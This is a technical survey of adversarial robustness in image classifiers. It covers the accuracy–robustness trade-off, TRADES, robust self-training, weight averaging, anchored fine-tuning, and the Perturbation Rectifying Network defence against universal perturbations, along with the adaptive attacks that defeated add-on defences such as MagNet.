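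An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, so that the average becomes $-0.03y$. This reduces the accuracy of the classifier that uses the weak features from 99.9% to 0.1%. The attacker can't change the sign of $x_1$ with the same budget, because $x_1$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, so the classifier that uses only $x_1$ still has 95% accuracy.

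One might hope to combine the two kinds of feature and get most of both benefits. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this fails. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with this budget. For $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has $\delta = 0.01$, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. At 95%, the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it.

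The number 19 comes from cases where the two kinds of feature disagree. In unaltered data, this happens mainly when $x_1$ is wrong, as it is in 5% of examples, and a classifier with high clean accuracy must follow the weak features in those cases. But an attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% by reversing the weak features, and the classifier cannot tell the two situations apart. If it follows $x_1$ in a fifth of all disagreements, it loses a fifth of 5%, or one point of clean accuracy, and gains a fifth of 95%, or 19 points of robust accuracy.

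This bound holds for every classifier and any amount of training data, so the trade-off in this task comes from the data distribution. Adversarial training would still be worthwhile here, since it lowers clean accuracy by a few points and raises robust accuracy from under 1% to 95%.

The proof cannot show whether photographs resemble the example. Tsipras and colleagues offered some evidence from linear classifiers that distinguish a handwritten 5 from a 7. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only slightly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored them. With ordinary training on the more informative pixels alone, classifiers were also robust, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. These results fit the example well, but separating two digits with a linear classifier is a much simpler task than classifying ImageNet photographs.

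### TRADES and its adjustable weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that engineers can adjust. They started by splitting the robust error, the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right without an attack but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, within the attack budget.

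Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on the original image. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the original and on the worst altered copy, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The true label appears only in the first term, so the second also works on unlabelled images. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as $1/\lambda$, determines how much the second term counts.

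They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of the weight and attacked it with 20-step PGD. Five of the results show the pattern:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, the model loses more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0.

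A larger network had a clean accuracy of 95.3% after ordinary training. With a weight of 1, it had 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, and with a weight of 6, it had 84.9% and 56.6%. The higher weight raised the natural error from 11.4% to 15.1% and cut the boundary error from 39.5% to 28.3%. These boundary errors are probably too low, because PGD misses some attacks that would succeed. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) later tested TRADES on a ResNet-18 with $\beta = 1$ and reported 45.6% robust accuracy under PGD but 40.3% under AutoAttack.

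The split doesn't imply a trade-off, because it holds for every classifier by definition and allows both errors to be zero. Zhang and colleagues gave an example to show that the two can conflict. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ and gave neighbouring stripes opposite labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, but its robust error is also only 50% because no attack can change its answer.

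### Are image classes too close together?

In the stripe example, examples with opposite labels lie within the attacker's reach of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of real images. For every training image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label and measured the L-infinity distance between the two. They did the same for each test image and its nearest training image from another class, and the smallest distance was somewhat larger in all four datasets. The table gives the smallest distance between training images:

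| Dataset | Smallest distance | Usual budget | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

On the 0–255 scale, the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 54 in at least one pixel value. An attacker can change each value by at most 8, so the images stay far apart even if the attacker moves both towards each other. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates.

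Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker's budget is $r$. For each class $i$, compute

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i)$$

and choose the class with the smallest value. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class, so its score there is 0, and its score for every other class is at least 2. Moving the image by at most $r$ can change each score by at most 1. The correct score therefore stays at or below 1 and the others at or above 1, so the attacker can produce a tie at worst, and not even that if the classes are slightly further apart.

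This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are too similar for a robust classifier. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues is also correct, but the new theorem doesn't apply to their data. Their weak features can take any value in either class, so the classes overlap.

But the condition that Yang and colleagues checked is weak. The L-infinity distance between two photographs is the largest of the 3,072 differences between their pixel values, and nearly any two photographs differ a lot somewhere, even if both show cats. If someone shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, most images with different labels would still be far apart, and the same construction would give a robust classifier for them that was useless on new photographs. The construction also needs the distance to every possible image of a class, which nobody can compute from a finite sample.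 The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a network could learn it from 50,000 examples.

Yang and colleagues said that their measurements on finite datasets do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, and they treated learning as the remaining problem. They also measured how fast the outputs of trained networks change near the data. PGD training, TRADES and robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images, gave the smoothest and most robust networks, but all three had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training and improved both clean and robust accuracy on test images. Such a small change would be unlikely to improve both if present networks were already at a limit set by the data.

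### Losing accuracy for lack of data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training may miss a good classifier, even when one exists, because there are too few training examples. They studied linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, in cases where one linear predictor makes no errors, with or without an attack. Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in these cases, so the earlier explanations do not apply. They showed that adding altered examples to the training data can still raise the error on unaltered ones, even when every added example has exactly the right label.

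An example in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates how adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy. The original points lie close to a straight line, but the function that fits both them and the altered points is shaped like a staircase. Ordinary training needs only a few points to find the line. Adversarial training has to fit the steps, and it has little information about where they go in places without examples. Its disadvantage shrinks with more training points and would nearly disappear if there were points all along the line.

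The extra points don't need human labels, and a method for using unlabelled images already existed. In robust self-training, engineers

1. train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images;
2. use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones;
3. run adversarial training on both sets together.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, robust self-training improves the robust error without raising the ordinary error. For neural networks they have only experimental evidence, from CIFAR-10, where the method lowered both errors for L-infinity attacks and for rotations.

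Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that lack of data doesn't fully explain the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of the standard datasets and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they used very few images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it only as they added more. They explained the early gain as a kind of data augmentation, in which altered copies make up for missing examples. If lack of data were the whole explanation for the loss, it should have been worst with the smallest subsets.

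Those experiments used only as much data as the standard datasets contain, but later work has used far more. Bartoldson and colleagues set a CIFAR-10 record using 300 million synthetic images, with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The larger TRADES network had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under PGD, a weaker attack. The earlier results were therefore not close to any limit imposed by the data. The newer network was also much larger, so it is hard to say how much the extra images contributed.

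Measuring how much of the loss remains would require training the same large network on the same 300 million images without attacks, and *VanillaBench* contains no such comparison. No one has yet proved either that photographs make the trade-off inevitable or that enough data would remove it. Of the three arguments, the one from Raghunathan and colleagues seems the most useful in practice, because it gives a reason to use robust self-training, which has improved real classifiers.

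### Training two networks and averaging them

*Generalist++* reduces the loss without extra data. Its main results on clean accuracy first appeared in 2023, and the 2025 version extends them to ImageNet and to several norms. Wang and colleagues train two copies of a network, one on unaltered images and the other on adversarial examples, each with its own learning rate. A third set of weights is a running average of the two:

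$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\left(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{nat}}\right)$$

For the first 75 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, the two copies train separately. After that, both restart from the averaged weights every five epochs, which keeps them from drifting too far apart. The share $\gamma$ also changes, so the copy trained on unaltered images counts for more towards the end. Engineers keep only the averaged network, so each query takes the same computation as a single copy would. The added copy is trained without attacks, which takes much less computation than training the other one.

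The results below compare it with ordinary PGD training. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset and network | PGD training | *Generalist++* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.3% / 44.4% | 89.1% / 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3% / 46.1% | 91.0% / 52.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.1% / 23.9% | 63.0% / 24.0% |
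| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.7% / 25.6% | 66.7% / 26.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.0% / 35.0% | 65.5% / 35.9% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% / 38.1% | 68.9% / 39.6% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improve in every row, whereas changing $\beta$ trades one for the other. Simply mixing the two losses in one network raised clean accuracy to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but lowered robust accuracy to 40.1%.

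Some of the gain may come from averaging weights over time, which Wang and colleagues did not do for their PGD baseline. Averaging helped plain PGD training in *FastAT Benchmark*. The CIFAR-100 baseline also looks weak, because the larger network has lower clean accuracy than the smaller one, so the nine-point gain there probably exaggerates the benefit. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rises by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is small compared with the average loss of 8.5 points that Bunzel found there.

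### Anchoring a network to its earlier self

Another approach starts with a finished network and limits how far adversarial training can change it. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) applied this to systems that work out where someone took a photograph. Such a system converts each image into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and searches a database of photographs with known locations for the closest descriptor. Its accuracy, or recall, is the share of queries whose closest match shows the right place. On four test sets, an L-infinity attack with a budget of just 1/255 reduced the recall of two leading systems, SuperVLAD and BoQ, to 0.2% or less.

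Kira and colleagues trained the systems further with a loss of three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \|f_\theta(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The first part is the system's original training loss on unaltered images. The second requires an altered query $x'$ to stay closer to a photograph of the right place than to photographs of other places. The last part, the anchor, pulls the new network's descriptor of the altered image towards the original network's descriptor of the unaltered one. A rectifying network has a similar target, but this training changes the system's own weights.

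The limit on lost clean recall, set before the experiments, was five points on a validation set. Within that limit, the anchored versions of SuperVLAD and BoQ reached robust recalls of 47.3% and 55.3%, averaged over perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Without the anchor, every adversarially trained checkpoint of both systems lost more than five points, so none was usable. The systems trained without the anchor eventually became more robust than the anchored ones, but only after losing 13 to 14 points of clean recall.

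Comparison with the baseline somewhat overstates the anchor's benefit, because the baseline also used a different ranking loss. In a separate test on SuperVLAD, a version with the newer ranking loss but no anchor reached 50.8% robust recall, with a drop of 11.1 points in ordinary accuracy. That is a better trade-off than the baseline's, but the drop still exceeds the five-point limit.

The losses were larger on the test sets than on the validation set. Average clean recall for SuperVLAD fell from 84.2% to 71.9% with the anchor, and to 61.7% with plain adversarial training at its most robust checkpoint. Under attacks with a budget of 2/255, the two were almost equal, at 46.1% and 46.4%. At 4/255, plain adversarial training had a recall of 32.0%, compared with 22.8% with the anchor. The anchor therefore preserved about ten points of clean recall but lost about nine points under the stronger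 attack, relative to plain adversarial training.

The loss also depended on how much the test photographs differed from those used in training. Across the two systems, it was 1.6 to 2.5 points on one set of city photographs, but 17 to 24 points on two sets with large changes of season or lighting. Most, but not all, of this larger loss came from training for robustness. A copy of SuperVLAD that Kira and colleagues trained further without attacks also lost 6.5 points on one of those two sets. Keeping the loss within a limit on the validation set gave little indication of how large it would be on these sets.

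## Rectifying networks placed in front of a classifier

If retraining a classifier is impossible or would reduce its clean accuracy too much, engineers can leave its weights unchanged and put a second network in front of it. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) introduced one such network, the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN), which was the first defence designed specifically for universal perturbations. PRN is now mainly of historical interest, but other groups tested it in enough detail to show where this kind of add-on works and fails.

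### One pattern for every image

An attacker has to run PGD again for each image, but can compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to any image with almost no further computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced these perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) and measured them by their fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label the perturbation changes. The ratio was above 90% for some networks.

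Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the original algorithm:

1. Start with a blank pattern and a set of images.
2. Add the current pattern to an image. If the predicted label has already changed, go on to the next image.
3. If it hasn't, find the smallest further change that moves this image across the decision boundary, and add that change to the pattern.
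4. Pull the pattern back within the budget and go on to the next image.
5. Keep passing through the images until the pattern fools the required share of them.

It is surprising that a single perturbation works on many images, since each image would seem to need its own. Chaubey and colleagues attribute this to similarities between different parts of the decision boundary, which allow a perturbation in one direction to move many images across it. An attacker doesn't need many images to find such a direction. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that a pattern computed from 2,000 images fools ImageNet classifiers about half the time.

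Akhtar and colleagues limited perturbations to 10 in L-infinity norm on the 0–255 scale, two and a half times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet. Their L2 limit was 2,000 on the same scale, a typical change of about 5 for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Both limits are about 4% of the size of an average image in the same norm.

### Training PRN on the classifier's own predictions

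PRN takes an image and returns another of the same size. It consists of convolution layers, each of which slides small grids of weights across the image. Ten of them sit in five residual blocks, which are pairs of layers with a shortcut around them. To train it, Akhtar and colleagues attached it to the classifier's first layer, froze the classifier's weights and minimised

$$J(\theta_p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\ell_i^*, \ell_i)$$

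Here $\theta_p$ is PRN's weights and $\ell_i$ is the label the classifier alone gives to the original image. The label $\ell_i^*$ is the one PRN and the classifier together give to the training image, which may be the original or a perturbed copy. The gradient of the loss passes back through the frozen classifier and changes only PRN.

This loss needs no human labels, because the classifier supplies them. It also doesn't compare pixels, so PRN's output need not look exactly like the original image as long as the classifier classifies it the same way. About half the training images were unperturbed, which taught PRN to damage clean images as little as possible.

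PRN also needs many different perturbations to learn from, but the algorithm above is so slow that Akhtar and colleagues considered it infeasible to compute more than about a hundred. They computed 20 training perturbations for each norm and combined these to make synthetic ones, extending each set to 250. For L-infinity, the procedure starts from zero and repeatedly adds a small random amount of a randomly chosen computed perturbation until some value reaches the budget. It keeps the result only if its L2 norm is at least the average for the computed perturbations.

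The synthetic patterns usually fool the classifier on fewer images than the real ones do, but adding them made PRN train faster and perform better. They also add less variety than their number suggests. Akhtar and colleagues kept the similarity between any two real patterns of the same type at or below 0.15, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The two synthetic examples they show had similarities of 0.71 and 0.83 to their closest real patterns.

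### When the classifier sees the rectified image

Rectifying an image that nobody has attacked can lower accuracy by 1% to 2%. To avoid this, Akhtar and colleagues added a detector that decides which version of the image to use. Each query goes through these steps:

1. Run the image through PRN.
2. Subtract PRN's output from its input, which leaves the pattern that PRN removed.
3. Convert that pattern to greyscale and apply the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. JPEG compression uses the same transform.
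4. Give the log of each wave's strength to a support vector machine, a standard two-way classifier trained to tell perturbed images from clean ones.
5. If it reports a perturbation, classify PRN's output. Otherwise, classify the original image.

They had also considered removing the perturbation directly by compressing the image with the cosine transform, but choosing how much to compress was difficult without knowing whether anyone had attacked the image.

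### The reported results

Akhtar and colleagues defended GoogLeNet and two older ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and VGG-F. For each norm they kept five real patterns for testing, all with a fooling ratio of at least 80%, and added them at random to about half of 10,000 test images. Their main measure, the defence rate, is the defended system's accuracy on this mixture divided by the bare classifier's accuracy on the same images without perturbations.

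In the table, the first figure in each cell covers all test images, and the second covers only those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack:

| Trained on | Tested on | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2 | 97.4% / 94.8% | 96.4% / 93.6% | 95.5% / 91.4% |
| L-infinity | L-infinity | 96.4% / 93.7% | 95.2% / 92.5% | 92.2% / 87.9% |
| L-infinity | L2 | 97.5% / 94.9% | 93.6% / 90.1% | 90.0% / 85.9% |
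| L2 | L-infinity | 94.3% / 91.6% | 93.2% / 90.0% | 93.7% / 89.1% |

The second figures are lower because the classifier starts at 100% on those images, so its accuracy can only fall. On the full set, changing an image sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets some of the loss.

The 97.5% in the paper's abstract comes from GoogLeNet, with L-infinity patterns in training and L2 patterns in the test. The change of norm did no harm, and for VGG-F one cross-norm result is even better than the corresponding same-norm result. But the change was mild. The L-infinity patterns had L2 lengths of about 2,400 to 2,850, so a PRN trained on them was trained on changes larger in L2 than the test patterns. The same algorithm also generated every pattern used in training and testing.

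Changing the network made more difference. This table gives defence rates for L-infinity patterns on all test images:

| PRN trained for | Test patterns made for VGG-F | Test patterns made for CaffeNet | Test patterns made for GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 92.2% | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| CaffeNet | 88.9% | 95.2% | 85.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 74.8% | 73.8% | 96.4% |

CaffeNet and VGG-F have similar designs, and a PRN trained for one protects the other nearly as well as its own. The PRN trained for GoogLeNet transfers badly to both.

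### What a defence rate of 97.5% means

Half the test images are clean, so even a classifier without any defence gets a respectable score. If it labels 100 images correctly and a pattern with a fooling ratio of 80% is then added to 50 of them, the 50 clean images and 10 of the others keep their labels, which gives 60%. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) measured this baseline with their own patterns. On L-infinity attacks it was 59.6% for CaffeNet, 62.8% for VGG-F and 69.1% for GoogLeNet.

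The protection on attacked images is also lower than the defence rate. If the clean half loses nothing, PRN's best rate, 97.5%, means 95% on the attacked half. The lowest rate in the first table, 85.9% for VGG-F, means about 72%. More than a quarter of the attacked images that VGG-F had originally classified correctly were therefore misclassified, even though the test used the same algorithm as the training. PRN still clearly recovered most of the accuracy that the attacks had removed.

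PRN had very little effect on clean accuracy. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) later found that GoogLeNet's clean accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.9% with PRN in front of it. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same architecture, though they were also meant to resist far stronger attacks.

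### Thirteen times the classifier's computation

PRN has few weights, but it works on the full-size image from beginning to end. Akhtar and colleagues give 3 by 3 grids for the outer layers. If the residual blocks use the same grids and also keep the full resolution, the weights, leaving out the small bias terms, are:

| Layers | Weights |
|---|---|
| First convolution, from 3 channels to 64 | 1,728 |
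| Ten convolutions in the residual blocks, 64 to 64 | 368,640 |
| Convolution from 64 channels to 16 | 9,216 |
| Convolution from 16 channels to 3 | 432 |
| Total | 380,016 |

Each weight requires one multiply-add at each of the 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions in the image, for a total of about 19.1 billion per image. GoogLeNet needs only about 1.5 billion, because it shrinks the image in its first few layers. PRN therefore takes almost 13 times as much computation as the classifier it protects.

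The detector can't reduce this computation, because it works on the difference between PRN's input and output. PRN therefore has to process every image, including the clean ones whose rectified versions the system then throws away.

Training takes much less compute by comparison. Akhtar and colleagues trained on 200,000 image crops for at least five epochs. Five epochs is a million examples, fewer than one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and the training loop doesn't include an attack. Computing the real perturbations takes additional compute, but engineers do that only once for each classifier. A smaller rectifying network, or one that worked at lower resolution, would need less compute per query, perhaps with some loss of protection.

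### Patterns from other algorithms

Mopuri and colleagues tested PRN on universal perturbations from an algorithm of their own. The original algorithm pushes images across decision boundaries. Theirs doesn't look at the predicted labels at all, and tries to make the classifier's internal layers respond as strongly as possible to the pattern $\delta$ by minimising

$$-\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \|l_i(\delta)\|_2$$

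where $l_i(\delta)$ is the output of layer $i$ and $K$ is the number of layers. In this basic form, it needs no images. A stronger version adds $\delta$ to real images and maximises the responses to those. Both respect the same L-infinity budget of 10 that PRN's training patterns did.

The table compares PRN with simple image filters on GoogLeNet. The last two columns give the fooling ratio, so lower is better for the defence:

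| Defence | Clean accuracy | Fooling, original algorithm | Fooling, stronger version of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| PRN | 68.9% | 21.4% | 52.5% |
| JPEG compression at 50% | 64.2% | 31.4% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.1% | 32.8% | 32.7% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |

PRN had the lowest fooling ratio of the defences tested against the attack algorithm it was trained on, but the new algorithm still changed more than half the labels when PRN was in place. The smoothing filters did equally well against both algorithms, as expected from methods that use no information about either, but they lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points. That loss makes them a poor substitute for PRN, although Mopuri and colleagues are right that several of them protected better against the new patterns.

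They blamed PRN's training data, which came from a single algorithm. Borkar and colleagues' results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Their defence, selective feature regeneration, also keeps the classifier's weights frozen, but it adds small corrective networks inside the classifier, where they repair the outputs of the most vulnerable filters. They trained it on patterns from the same original algorithm, 25 real ones and 2,000 mixtures, and then tested it on six others. The scores below use the same half-clean mixture as before, divided by the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy:

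| Attack | Classifier | No defence | PRN | Adversarial training | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | CaffeNet | 64.5% | 72.9% | not tested | 94.1% |
| NAG | CaffeNet | 67.0% | 66.0% | not tested | 84.0% |
| Singular Fool | CaffeNet | 81.5% | 73.2% | not tested | 91.4% |
| GAP | ResNet-152 | 64.0% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 92.2% |
| G-UAP | ResNet-152 | 72.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% | 91.4% |
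| sPGD | ResNet-152 | 67.1% | 82.3% | 77.5% | 97.6% |

PRN did worse than no defence against two of the attacks. These figures are for PRN without its detector, so they include the damage to clean images, but with the original algorithm the detector had raised CaffeNet's score by less than two points. Borkar and colleagues were promoting a competing method. All six attacks targeted the classifier alone, so the high scores in the last column are against attackers who did not know about the defence.

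The adversarially trained network's scores are almost identical for the three attacks, while PRN's vary by five points. Adversarial training seems to have lowered the network's clean accuracy by a fixed amount, after which the attacker's choice of universal pattern made little difference.

PRN was just as sensitive to the size of the perturbation. On CaffeNet, its score fell from 93.6% at a budget of 10 to 60.3% at 15, where the undefended classifier scored 54.3%. At 25, where people can see the pattern, PRN scored less than one point above the undefended classifier. On VGG-16, which the original experiments had not included, PRN scored 69.0% against L-infinity attacks, compared with 68.1% for no defence. Feature regeneration scored 95.2% on CaffeNet at a budget of 15 and 96.3% on VGG-16 at a budget of 10.

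### Training the classifier against universal patterns

A universal perturbation within the budget is one of the changes that ordinary adversarial training already considers. Chaubey and colleagues express this as an inequality between three average losses:

$$\rho_{\text{exp}} \le \rho_{\text{uni}} \le \rho_{\text{adv}}$$

The loss on clean images, $\rho_{\text{exp}}$, is the smallest of the three. The loss under the worst single pattern, $\rho_{\text{uni}}$, can't exceed $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, the loss when the attacker chooses the worst change for each image separately. Lowering $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ therefore lowers the upper bound on the loss that any universal pattern can cause, whichever algorithm produced it. This bound holds only for a fixed budget, so it doesn't cover a pattern of size 10 used against a classifier trained on changes of size 4.

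Defending against universal patterns alone doesn't require full adversarial training. Early attempts to use less computation retrained the classifier on a fixed set of patterns, but Borkar and colleagues report that the networks overfitted to that set, so new patterns still fooled them. Universal adversarial training, which Chaubey and colleagues describe in their survey, keeps a single pattern and improves it throughout training. For each batch of images, it updates the classifier's weights to lower the loss and the pattern to raise it. A more efficient version computes both gradients in one backward pass, much as free adversarial training does. Because all the images share the pattern, this version doesn't have to replay each batch, and training takes hardly more computation than usual.

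This weakens the argument that PRN saves computation, since PRN also multiplies the computation needed for every query. PRN's remaining advantages are that it works with a classifier nobody can retrain and that it loses very little clean accuracy.

Researchers have continued to develop both attacks and defences. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks were weaker than they could have been because they worked against one fixed set of weights. Their method varies the model and the data while it computes the pattern. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) is one of the newer defences. An add-on that learns the patterns of particular algorithms, as PRN did, would need updating to handle new attacks.

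### PRN and the classifier form one network

Akhtar and colleagues saw secrecy as one of PRN's benefits, because PRN and its detector sit outside the classifier and an operator can keep them hidden even from an attacker who has the classifier's weights. In a footnote, they concede that PRN and the classifier are differentiable from end to end, and that an attacker who knew PRN could find stronger attacks. They add that the detector would catch stronger perturbations more easily.

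End-to-end differentiability means that the attacker can compute how the final loss depends on every pixel of the original image. With $g$ for the rectifying network and $f$ for the classifier, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_u L(f(u),y)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_g(x)$ records how each pixel that leaves the rectifying network responds to each pixel that enters it. The other factor is the gradient at the point where the two networks join. PRN's own training uses that gradient, since the loss has to travel back through the classifier to reach PRN's weights. A rectifying network that engineers can train in this way is therefore one that an attacker can differentiate, and standard software will do it automatically.

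Borkar and colleagues gave the original universal attack access to PRN's gradients and kept the perturbation budget at 10. The attack reached a fooling ratio of 87% on CaffeNet with PRN in place, compared with 90% for CaffeNet alone, so PRN provided almost no protection. This test covered only the rectifying network, and an attacker facing the full system would also have to get past the detector.

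Their own defence held up better, with a fooling ratio of at most 42% after 600 passes of the attack. They had made this add-on robust through adversarial training, repeatedly attacking it and training it on the results.

### MagNet and the attacker's own copy

An attack on MagNet in 2017 showed that keeping an add-on secret helps less than one might expect. *MagNet* (2017), by Meng and Chen, uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They are trained only on normal images, so they reconstruct those well and unusual ones badly. A detector rejects any input that differs too much from its reconstruction. A second autoencoder, the reformer, reconstructs the remaining inputs and passes the results to the classifier. MagNet picks the reformer at random from several to make attacks harder.

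Unlike PRN, MagNet is trained without attacks, so Meng and Chen hoped that it would generalise. On MNIST, it rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of the adversarial examples from an attack by Carlini and Wagner that had defeated earlier defences. The attacker in that test did not know about MagNet. Meng and Chen also claimed protection against an attacker who knew MagNet was in use and had the classifier's weights but not the autoencoders'.

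Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, took them at their word and trained 32 autoencoders themselves. They then searched for a single altered image that would fool the classifier through all 32, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell_c(x') + d\,\ell_d(x')$$

The first term keeps the change small. The term $\ell_c$ pushes the classifier towards the wrong label whichever reformer processes the image first, and $\ell_d$ penalises the image whenever one of the detectors would reject it. The weights $c$ and $d$ balance the three terms. The attack used stricter detectors than the real ones, which left a margin for differences between the copies and the original.

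The resulting images fooled the real MagNet, whose weights the attackers had never used, 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The changes had to be about 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than those needed to fool an undefended classifier, so MagNet made the attack only slightly harder. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) later reported that MagNet could fail even when the attacker was unaware of it, if the attack measured changes in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to individual values.

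The same approach would probably work on PRN. Its architecture and training procedure are public, and it doesn't even choose among several networks at random. An attacker could also use a term like $\ell_d$ to make the altered image get past PRN's detector.

Carlini and Wagner also examined APE-GAN, which cleans images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one network to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. They applied their existing attack to the cleaner and classifier combined, and it succeeded every time. The attacked images were at an average L2 distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the attack made the cleaner increase that distance to 5.8.

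### The guided denoiser

A denoiser that tries to restore the original pixels leaves behind a small amount of noise, which grows as it passes through the classifier's layers and can still produce a wrong label. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) call this error amplification in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. To address it, they trained the denoiser with a loss that compares the classifier's internal responses to the denoised and clean images.

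*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) lists three variants, which take that response from the last convolution layer, the raw class scores or the classification loss. The third variant is close to PRN's training, although Liao and colleagues were defending against changes computed separately for each image. Their entry won the defence competition at the NIPS conference by a wide margin.

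Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. They could also make the system return any label they chose, every time.

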